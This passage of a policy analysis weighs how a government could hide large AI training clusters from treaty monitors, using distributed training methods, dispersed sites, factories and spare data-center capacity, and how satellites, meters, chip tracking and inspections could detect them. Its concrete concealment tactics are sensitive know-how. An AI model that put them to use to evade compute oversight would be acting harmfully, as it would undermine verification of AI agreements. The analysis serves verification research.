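Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Covenant-72B* what they call the largest training run over the internet by separate participants. Up to 20 participants at a time, most with a single server of eight Nvidia B200 chips, trained a model with 72 billion parameters. Uploads were limited to 110 megabits per second, a speed that a small office might have. In each cycle, the participants trained for 20 minutes and then exchanged heavily compressed corrections for 70 seconds, so the chips computed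 for about 94.5 percent of the time. The figure was about 82 percent for INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters that the company Prime Intellect trained in 2024.

The finished model did about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained conventionally in 2023. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 percent for Llama, but did worse on several other tests. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that differences in training data make the comparison imprecise. The main limitation is the run's small size. An eight-chip B200 server draws about 14 kW, so the whole run needed around 0.3 MW, one five-hundredth of the 150 MW example.

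Google DeepMind (2026) trained a smaller model, with 12 billion parameters, across four American regions connected by links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. It used Decoupled DiLoCo, a method in which no site has to wait for the others.

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs done over the internet used about a thousandth of the computing behind Grok 4, a leading model of that year. The computing used in such runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for leading models. Epoch AI still doubted that they would catch up this decade, mainly because the small companies and volunteers behind them could not gather enough chips.

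A government in breakout already has the chips. It also doesn't need to guard against dishonest volunteers, which is the purpose of much of Covenant-72B's design. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) uses "distributed" only for training that one organization coordinates across distant sites, and a secret state program would fit that definition. Epoch AI's forecast about volunteer networks is therefore weak evidence of what a state could do.

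### Lost efficiency

A state would still face the technical drawbacks. Epoch AI calculates from published experiments that training with DiLoCo at eight sites takes 1.5 times as much computing as at one site to reach the same result. If each further eightfold increase in sites multiplied the computing needed by 1.5 again, ten sites would need 1.6 times as much as one site, a hundred 2.5 times and a thousand 3.8 times. At a hundred sites, the 100,000 H100s would then achieve about as much as 41,000 in one building. The state could compensate by training for longer, or by adding chips, which would give it more to hide.

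This extrapolation goes far beyond the measurements, and newer results are more favorable. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports little or no loss of quality from dividing the training of models with up to 9 billion parameters among eight groups of chips. A model with 5 billion parameters averaged 69.8 on text tests, compared with 70.1 after ordinary training, while using about a hundredth of the bandwidth. But *SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, 2026) shows that quality still fell as copies of the model were added in an existing method where sites exchange parameters directly with their neighbors. The paper's own method limits the decline. Neither result shows what would happen to a frontier model at a hundred sites.

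Memory sets a lower limit on the size of a site. Most of these methods require every site to update a full copy of the model, as *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) points out. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a trillion parameters need 16 terabytes, or 200 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. A 1.5 MW site has enough, but a 150 kW site with 100 H100s does not. The same paper proposes giving each site only part of the model, and tests this with 2 billion parameters on 16 separate chips. An evader who chose a thousand sites would have to make a similar method work for a model hundreds of times larger.

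Dispersal also makes sabotage by a rival less effective. In ordinary training, one failure can stop the entire run. Decoupled DiLoCo continues with whichever sites report back, and a missing site can rejoin later. Douillard and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year. With the chips split into eight groups, the system did 88 percent of the work they could have done without failures, compared with 58 percent for ordinary training that can continue on fewer chips after a failure. An attacker who destroyed one of ten equal sites would remove a tenth of the computing and leave the rest running. The computers that merge the updates would be a better target, but they use ordinary processors and could have a backup elsewhere.

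The method also works with a mixture of hardware. Douillard and colleagues combined two generations of Google's chips without losing quality, even though the slowest group ran 18 percent behind the fastest. They also added temporary groups of chips during a run to imitate capacity that becomes free at night. A government could use these techniques to train a model on old chips and in idle hours at declared data centers.

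The power swings that could identify training would also be weaker. Sites that rarely exchange updates don't compute and pause in unison, so their swings partly cancel out. If the full cluster's power swings by 25 MW, as estimated earlier, splitting it into ten independent sites would reduce the combined swing to about 8 MW, and splitting it into a hundred would reduce it to 2.5 MW. If every site stopped to exchange updates at the same time, as in Covenant-72B, the total load would dip for about a minute every 21 minutes, but Decoupled DiLoCo avoids these pauses.

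### Work that needs little coordination

Some stages of AI development are much easier to spread over many sites than the initial training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and the developer trains it further on the attempts that scored well. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, which different sites can produce separately. Epoch AI describes one such run, INTELLECT-2, in which more than 800 machines took part over the internet. The machines producing attempts used four times as much computing as those updating the model.

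The sites must still receive the updated model regularly. *TensorHub* (2026) tested this with the training in one data center and the attempts in another. At first, each chip waited 7.8 seconds for an update. When one pair of chips fetched the update and passed it to the others in the building, only that pair waited for the long-distance transfer, and its wait was 2.5 seconds.

Running a finished model needs even less coordination, because each copy can work alone. A model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 1 terabyte, which fits in the memory of 16 H100s. Two servers, drawing about 24 kW together, could therefore run one copy without exceeding the limit of 16 H100s in the strictest proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten review. A state that had already trained or stolen a powerful model could spread thousands of copies over ordinary offices with almost no loss of efficiency.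 Power use and waste heat are much better signs of secret training than of secret use of a model.

### More sites, more chances of discovery

Dispersal has an obvious drawback for the evader, because every extra site is another one that someone might find. If observers have a probability p of finding each of n sites, and the discoveries are independent, their chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

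The chances per site in the table are illustrations, since no one has measured them.

| Sites | Chance of finding each | Chance of finding at least one | Average number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1% | 63% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% | 1 |

With these numbers, going from ten sites to a hundred makes discovery more likely, because the chance of finding each site, p, falls only fivefold while the number of sites rises tenfold. From a hundred to a thousand, the two changes cancel out. Splitting the computers among more sites helps the evader only if p falls faster than the size of each site. If p fell a hundredfold with each tenfold reduction in size, the chance of finding at least one site would drop from 40 percent with ten sites to 5 percent with a hundred and 0.5 percent with a thousand.

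Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis suggests that p falls steeply between 10 MW and 1 MW, where the most distinctive cooling equipment disappears. Below 1 MW, there is less distinctive equipment left to remove, while every new site still involves a building, deliveries and people who know about it. An evader might therefore do best with sites of one or a few megawatts, which also avoid the memory problem.

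The assumption that sites are detected independently is doubtful, because all of them might share the same disguise. Suppose there is an even chance that the observers' method finds each site with a probability of 2 percent, and an even chance that it finds nothing. The average is still 1 percent per site, but the chance of finding at least one of a hundred sites falls from 63 to 43 percent.

Discovering one site can also lead observers to others, because the same contractor may have fitted out many of the buildings and data lines connect them. A defector from the office that runs the program could reveal every location at once. Chip records also link the sites, and dividing a cluster does not reduce the number of chips the state has to account for.

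A program spread over many sites could be likely to get caught and still be nearly safe from sabotage. Treaty inspectors may need to find only one undeclared site to prove a violation, although a government could blame 1,000 unregistered chips on a private company. An attacker needs to find most of the sites. The average share found equals p, however many sites there are, so if p is 1 percent, a rival would on average find one site in a hundred, and the rest would keep training.

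### Computers inside working factories

Many of the best hiding places already use a lot of electricity. A working factory's production explains its power line, cooling towers, guards and trucks. The analyst therefore has to work out whether part of the factory's load is powering hidden computers, rather than simply find a large load.

A computing site in a factory is harder to detect when it accounts for a smaller share of the factory's load. Including overhead, a 15 MW site would add 4 percent to the consumption of a 500 MW smelter, which the smelter could offset by making slightly less metal. The same site would add almost 40 percent at a 50 MW paper mill, and an analyst with the mill's electricity and sales records would probably notice. A 1.5 MW site would add only 4 percent at that mill. Dividing the cluster into smaller sites therefore means that many more factories could hide one.

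Computers hidden in a factory may be easiest to detect when the factory shuts down. Most plants close at times for maintenance, holidays or strikes, and their power use falls to what the lighting and a few pumps need. If a mill's load never dropped below 2 MW during a two-week closure, something else would have to be running. Smelters rarely shut down, because the metal in their cells would solidify. Thermal images are less useful at factories, because an analyst would have to distinguish one warm unit from many others on the same roof.

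Secret computing is hardest to detect in an ordinary data center. A data center with a capacity of 75 MW that normally runs at 70 percent could give 15 MW to a secret project and still use only 90 percent of its capacity, without any new equipment outdoors. Its power supply, cooling, staff and internet traffic all have an innocent explanation. Its chips may even be the kind a forbidden project would use, so the only difference may be the software they run.

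### What an inspector could add

Inspectors who can enter the building can settle most of these cases quickly. A 15 MW site holds 1,250 servers of eight H100s each, and a 1.5 MW site holds 125. At either site, inspectors could easily tell the servers from papermaking machinery. They could also meter the main supply and the declared machines, then follow the cables to whatever uses the rest of the power.

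At a data center, inspectors would have to check what the servers are doing. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime with permanent access for inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic outside the chips, and repeat runs of declared work to check the results. If doubts remain, the operator has to switch the hardware off. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to be technically sufficient, though some parts are unfinished. The regime works only in buildings that inspectors know about.

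Six of the eight proposals reviewed include challenge inspections, which let one party demand a visit to an undeclared building it suspects. Even random visits could be effective, because an inspector recognizes a small server room almost as easily as a large one. If ten large sites are hidden among 1,000 plausible factories, inspectors who visit 300 of them at random have a 97 percent chance of finding at least one. With the same number of visits, the chance is still 95 percent for a hundred medium sites among 10,000 premises. It falls to 26 percent for a thousand small sites among a million ordinary businesses, unless electricity records or tips shorten the list.

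These figures assume that the government cannot empty a building before the inspectors arrive. The 13 servers of a 150 kW site fit in one truck, so a day's warning would be enough to remove them. Moving 1,250 servers would take many trucks and probably several days, and the crew would have to leave behind heavy power cables and cooling pipes that a paper mill would not need.

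## How early and how surely a breakout would show

A crew can empty a 150 kW site in a day, but setting up 100,000 H100s somewhere new takes weeks at least. A rival that notices in time can protest, demand an inspection or start its own breakout. The time it has to respond depends mainly on whether the other state must first build a data center or can move chips into a building that already has power and cooling.

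### Building a new site

The largest American sites take 1 to 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, though the one-year figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2. Sites start operating well before they reach that size. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years. The 150 MW example is much smaller and might be ready sooner, unless it has to wait for transformers.

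Epoch AI dates the start of construction from permits or the first visible clearing of land. Low-resolution images are available about every three days, so in clear weather an analyst watching the right place should notice ground works within a week or two. The start of operation is harder to date. If no document gives the date, Epoch AI assumes computing begins 150 days after builders finish the roof, or later if cooling or power equipment is still missing. The table applies this delay to a one-year and a two-year build, counting months from the start of ground works.

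| Sign | One-year build | Two-year build | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders for transformers or generators | Before month 0 | Before month 0 | A factory, mine or power company |
| Ground works | Month 0 | Month 0 | Any large building |
| Finished roof | Month 7 | Month 19 | A warehouse |
| Cooling units and substation | About months 7 to 12 | About months 19 to 24 | An ordinary data center |
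| First heat | Month 12 | Month 24 | Tests of the cooling plant with electric heaters |
| Full load | Up to several months later | Up to several months later | An ordinary data center |

An analyst therefore has a year or two of warning that something large is being built, but perhaps only five months of warning that it is a data center. Faster construction mostly shortens the period before the roof is on, when the building's purpose is unclear. A three-month training run would end at least eight months after the cooling equipment began to appear, which is enough time for diplomacy if someone recognized the site at once.

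Builders are finding ways to build faster. Meta's first five buildings at New Albany, Ohio, took two to three years. For the next five halls it used tents, all begun between April and June of a single year. Satellite images soon showed all five standing, according to *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*. The tents cover about 58,000 square meters, almost twice the floor area needed in the 150 MW example. Meta still had to fit them out, and expected to finish within a year of starting the tents.

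Delays are common. Random Chaos' *Satellite imagery shows 40% of US AI data centers will miss 2026* (2026) reports that nearly 40 percent of the projects due in 2026 are running more than three months late, according to SynMax's data. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), based on weekly satellite monitoring of 138 American projects, found that projects breaking ground now take about five months less to build than earlier ones. Projects still run late because companies have promised dates that even faster construction cannot meet. These delays make an unfinished site hard to interpret. If nothing happens at a building for half a year, the project may be short of electricians, or a government may be keeping the shell in reserve.

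### Moving chips into a building that is ready

Some suitable buildings already have a power supply. OpenAI's Stargate project is turning a former Foxconn factory in Lordstown, Ohio, into a data center. The factory already had a substation connected to it. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* forecasts that the site will reach at most 300 MW, which is still 1.5 times what the 150 MW example needs with overhead.

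The first 100,000 H100s of xAI's Colossus also went into an existing building, a former appliance factory in Memphis. Nvidia reported that the project took 122 days and that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. In that time xAI also had to bring in turbines and cooling equipment. A state that had installed both in advance could skip most of that work. It would still have to move 12,500 servers, or 250 truckloads of 50, which might take a well-organized crew three weeks to two months.

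Before the move, an analyst could look for buildings with more power and cooling capacity than they use, but there are many of these. At the 96 sites that Epoch AI covers, the ordinary gap between capacity and average draw totals 4 to 8 GW, or 20 to 40 times the facility power of the 150 MW example. Companies also change their plans partway through, as OpenAI did when it pulled out of an expansion at Abilene, and an abandoned expansion may leave equipment unused.

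During the move, power load and heat fall at the sites the chips leave. The drop would be unmistakable if all 100,000 H100s came from one campus that held nothing else. Suppose instead they came from a campus with 1 GW of IT power, which could draw 1.3 GW in total and normally draws 70 percent of that, or 910 MW. Removing the chips would lower its average load by about 137 MW, or 15 percent. But if the remaining chips had enough work to run at 82 percent of capacity, the campus would again draw 910 MW, and its meter would show no lasting change.

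A fall in load also has several innocent causes.

| Cause | What the load does | What would help to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Falls for days or weeks and then recovers | A schedule announced in advance |
| Upgrade | Falls for weeks or months, then often rises above its old level | New equipment arrives, and the old chips have a buyer |
| Weak demand | Falls at many companies' sites, usually slowly | Idle chips keep drawing some power, and prices for computing fall |
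| Removal of chips | Falls and stays down, unless other chips take over the work | Trucks leave, and the chips appear in no other declared site |

An idle H100 still draws about 100 of its 700 watts, so if a building's load drops below a seventh of its usual level, weak demand alone is a poor explanation. Someone must have switched the servers off or taken them away. An upgrade is the hardest cause to rule out, because the operator does remove thousands of working chips, and only sales records or an inspection can show where they went.

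Thermal satellites may be too slow to help. Landsat's clear images might be 24 days apart, so a three-week move could be over before the next one. A sharper satellite could take an image sooner, but only if somebody had requested it. A move into a prepared building might give a few weeks of warning or none.

A state could also divert chips on their way from the factory, before anyone had declared them. Power use at known sites would not fall, so the only physical signs would be the new site's power use, its heat, and any traces of the shipments.

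### One real site among ten thousand buildings

An alarm is weaker evidence of hidden AI computing when more innocent buildings could have caused it. Suppose that one of 10,000 buildings hides AI computing, and an analyst screens them all for cooling equipment too large for the building's apparent use. The method flags 90 percent of real sites and 1 percent of other buildings. On average, it produces about 100 false alarms and 0.9 correct ones, so a flagged building has only about a 0.9 percent chance of being the real site.

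Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds:

odds after the test = odds before × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

= (1 ÷ 9,999) × (0.90 ÷ 0.01) ≈ 1 ÷ 111.

The analyst could then check the flagged buildings' electricity records for a steady load that the business there would not account for. If this check has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the earlier ones, it multiplies the odds by 90 again. About one false alarm remains, and the chance that a building flagged by both methods is the real site rises to 45 percent. A third independent check, perhaps on server deliveries, would raise it to nearly 99 percent. But each check misses a tenth of real sites, so an analyst who required all three checks to flag a building would miss the real site 27 percent of the time.

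The assumption that the two checks make independent errors is weak, because a cryptocurrency mine or an ordinary data center needs a lot of cooling for the same reason that it draws a steady load. Suppose half of the 100 false alarms are buildings of this kind, and the electricity check flags them all too. About 50 false alarms then remain instead of one. A building that both methods flag has only a 1.6 percent chance of being the real site, barely better than after the cooling check alone.

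To avoid this, the analyst needs evidence that ordinary data centers do not produce. A reliable list of declared data centers and mines would be enough, because the analyst could remove those 50 buildings before checking the rest. Under the same assumptions, the chance for a building flagged by both methods would then be 62 percent. The list would not reveal secret work inside the declared buildings, so inspectors would have to look for that separately.

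How much a search that finds nothing should reassure a government depends partly on how likely the search was to find a hidden site. Suppose the government thought there was a 20 percent chance that a rival had one. If its search would find such a site 80 percent of the time, an empty result would lower that chance to about 5 percent. If the search would succeed only 30 percent of the time, the chance would still be about 15 percent. Nobody has measured the detection rate for disguised sites, so a government would have to guess it.

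An analyst can act without near certainty, since 100 flagged buildings are few enough to photograph in detail or visit. Politicians may find it harder to act on a probability of 45 percent. *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, an essay on the scenario described next, points out that in the failures the scenario imagines, the monitoring works but the people in charge explain the alarm away. This is easy to do when maintenance or a cryptocurrency mine could also account for the evidence.

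### The covert project in Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters around Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*. In this scenario the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and each assumes that the other will cheat if it can. In one branch, a covert Chinese project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the scenario's world total of about 200 million at the start of 2029.

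In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander writes that most existing chips are in data centers whose size and power use make them hard to hide, and that the two governments would trace the rest through the customer records of chip designers and factories. The plan's team expects to find 98.5 percent of existing chips this way. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of a podcast interview, about 99 percent of AI computing is in large data centers that a state could declare.

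The team estimates with 80 percent confidence that if China began to divert chips a year before the deal and did it competently, it could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. A reader's comment under *Additional research for Plan A* quotes this range and a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The post's author replies that the median is "before accounting for detection", which presumably refers to detection after the diversion. The post also says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain. Alexander's missing 1.5 percent lies at the pessimistic end of the range, and the 500,000 in the scenario's branch is a third of the median.

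Power requirements depend on the age of the chips. The table uses the efficiencies given for Epoch AI's sites and adds 30 percent for overhead.

| Hardware | IT power for 500,000 H100-equivalents | Facility power for 500,000 | Facility power for 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 750 MW | 975 MW | 2,925 MW |
| Like Colossus 2 today | 425 MW | 550 MW | 1,660 MW |
| Average projected for Omaha in 2028 | 220 MW | 285 MW | 860 MW |
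| Fifth Omaha building, 2028 | 100 MW | 130 MW | 390 MW |

Chips diverted in 2028 would probably be a mix of the newest hardware and some a few years older, so the covert project could plausibly draw 130 to 550 MW. At a single site, that load would require a substation and rows of cooling equipment like those of a large commercial campus. A 220 MW project split into 1.5 MW sites would need almost 150 of them. If observers had an independent 1 percent chance of finding each site, they would have a 77 percent chance of finding at least one.

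A member of the team has written that a project of this size would very likely be detected, but with less confidence than the claim that better technology would rule one out by 2040. That technology includes lie detectors, which would have to become far more reliable than today's, and methods of auditing AI work without exposing its secrets. Neither would detect power or heat. The project's long duration helps the observer. If the chance of discovery is 10 percent a year, it reaches 65 percent within ten years, and at 20 percent a year it reaches 89 percent. These figures again assume that each year's chance is independent, but a disguise that works in the first year may well work in the tenth.

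Plan A expects a covert project to be slow, so it doesn't depend on finding every chip. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research, 200 times as many as the covert project has. Alexander reports that even with 1.5 percent of the world's computing, a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. One reader asked why it would take more than ten years to do what the open projects were about to do in one, especially as the deal makes research public. The team answered that computing drives much of the progress, and that the deal favors larger computers over better algorithms because algorithms leak to cheats.

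How sensitive detection has to be depends on how much a covert project could gain. A member of the team concedes that a project with 100,000 chips would gain little under Plan A but might gain a real advantage if everyone else had shut down their AI chip industry. Observers would therefore have to find the 150 MW example, or its 20 MW successor, under a strict ban, but might be able to miss it safely under a managed slowdown.

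*Additional research for Plan A* cites Tom Davidson's criticism that the slowdown deal piles up "dry tinder", a large stock of declared computing that a government could turn to forbidden research if the rules broke down. The government would not have to build or move anything, and the meters might not register any change. To address this, Plan A would give each rival a kill switch for the other's new data centers, or put those data centers in third countries, where an attacker could destroy them without starting a world war.

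### Counting chips or looking for buildings

Scher and Thiergart's preference for tracking chips seems best justified for this kind of project, because inspectors can count chips at the factory no matter how well a state later disguises its buildings. As FAS notes in its guide, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that it is difficult to determine the number and type of chips from satellite images.

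Tracking has to be extremely accurate, however. The covert project in the scenario has 500,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of a percent of a world stock of 200 million. To notice that many missing, inspectors would have to count the stock to within that margin. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about 5 percent of chips to stay unaccounted for, 20 times as much. They worked from public data, and governments with access to Nvidia's and Huawei's customer records should do better. Chips also break, and companies scrap or resell them, so some gaps would have innocent causes.

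The two methods are more useful together. Chip records can show how many chips are missing, so investigators can search for a power and heat load of a known size. A million missing H100s would draw 1 to 1.5 GW if they were running. If a thorough search of likely buildings found only a small part of that load, the rest of the chips might be in storage, abroad or in very small sites. The search also checks the records, since forging an invoice doesn't change how much electricity the chips need.

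Baker and several coauthors have since proposed a verification system with six largely independent layers. The layers would include security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and measures that rely on people, such as protection for whistleblowers. Most of the layers check what known chips are doing, so they complement a search for unknown sites. Whistleblowers could help with both. Much of the technology has yet to be built or tested against a determined cheat.

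*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that, with a serious effort, states could verify rules on AI work done on known chips in data centers within a few years. One scheme would need special hardware in each data center and a separate data center, trusted by all parties, to check the results without revealing private data. Undeclared sites need other tools, and the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without the other side's cooperation.

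### What an agreement could add

**Declared baselines.** Each state would list its data centers above a certain size, with their location, grid connection, cooling capacity and usual load. The New START treaty of 2010 required the United States and Russia to exchange similar lists of missiles, bombers and bases twice a year. The lists would keep ordinary data centers from causing false alarms, as in the calculation above. Failing to declare a data center would itself be a violation, so an inspector wouldn't have to prove what its computers were working on.

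**Shared meter data.** Inspectors could seal meters on the supply lines of declared sites and receive the readings directly. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the International Atomic Energy Agency installed instruments at Natanz that continuously measured the plant's uranium enrichment level. At a site drawing 195 MW, a meter accurate to half a percent could be off by about 1 MW, enough to power 500 H100s with their overhead. Hourly readings would reveal a fall in load within a day, and the operator would have to explain it. They would also reveal some information about a company's business, but much less than second-by-second readings, which show how power use rises and falls during training.

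The parties would promise not to jam or blind each other's satellites, and not to deliberately hide equipment from them. The Soviet Union and the United States made this promise in their 1972 agreements on missile defenses and offensive missiles. The agreement on offensive missiles added that neither side had to change its current construction practices. A similar exception would matter a great deal for data centers, since some commercial sites already keep their cooling equipment or substations out of sight. Negotiators would have to decide which ordinary designs count as concealment. They could also borrow from the 1991 START treaty, which let each side ask the other to move mobile missile launchers into the open for satellites to photograph. The equivalent for a data center might be to cut power to a supposedly idle building for an hour while a thermal satellite and the grid operator monitored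 it.

**Visits to suspect sites.** In 1999 North Korea let American inspectors into a mountain site at Kumchang-ri, where American intelligence suspected a secret nuclear plant. The inspectors found empty tunnels. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives every member the right to demand such a visit, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because a false accusation is embarrassing and invites one in return. The convention also allows up to 108 hours between the inspectors' arrival in the country and their entry to the site. A crew could remove the 125 servers of a 1.5 MW site in that time, unless inspectors were already watching the exits.

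These measures would add the most warning when chips move into a building that is ready, the case where warning is otherwise shortest. A declared baseline would identify spare capacity in advance, meters would show the drop in load at the site the chips left, and a visit could establish where they had gone. The measures would help less with chips that a state had diverted before it signed.

All of these methods except the satellites also depend on continued cooperation. American and Russian inspectors stopped visiting each other's bases under New START in March 2020 because of the pandemic. The visits had not resumed when Russia suspended the treaty in 2023, and it expired in February 2026. A government preparing a breakout would have good reason to want such a pause, and its rivals could not tell at first whether its explanation was true.
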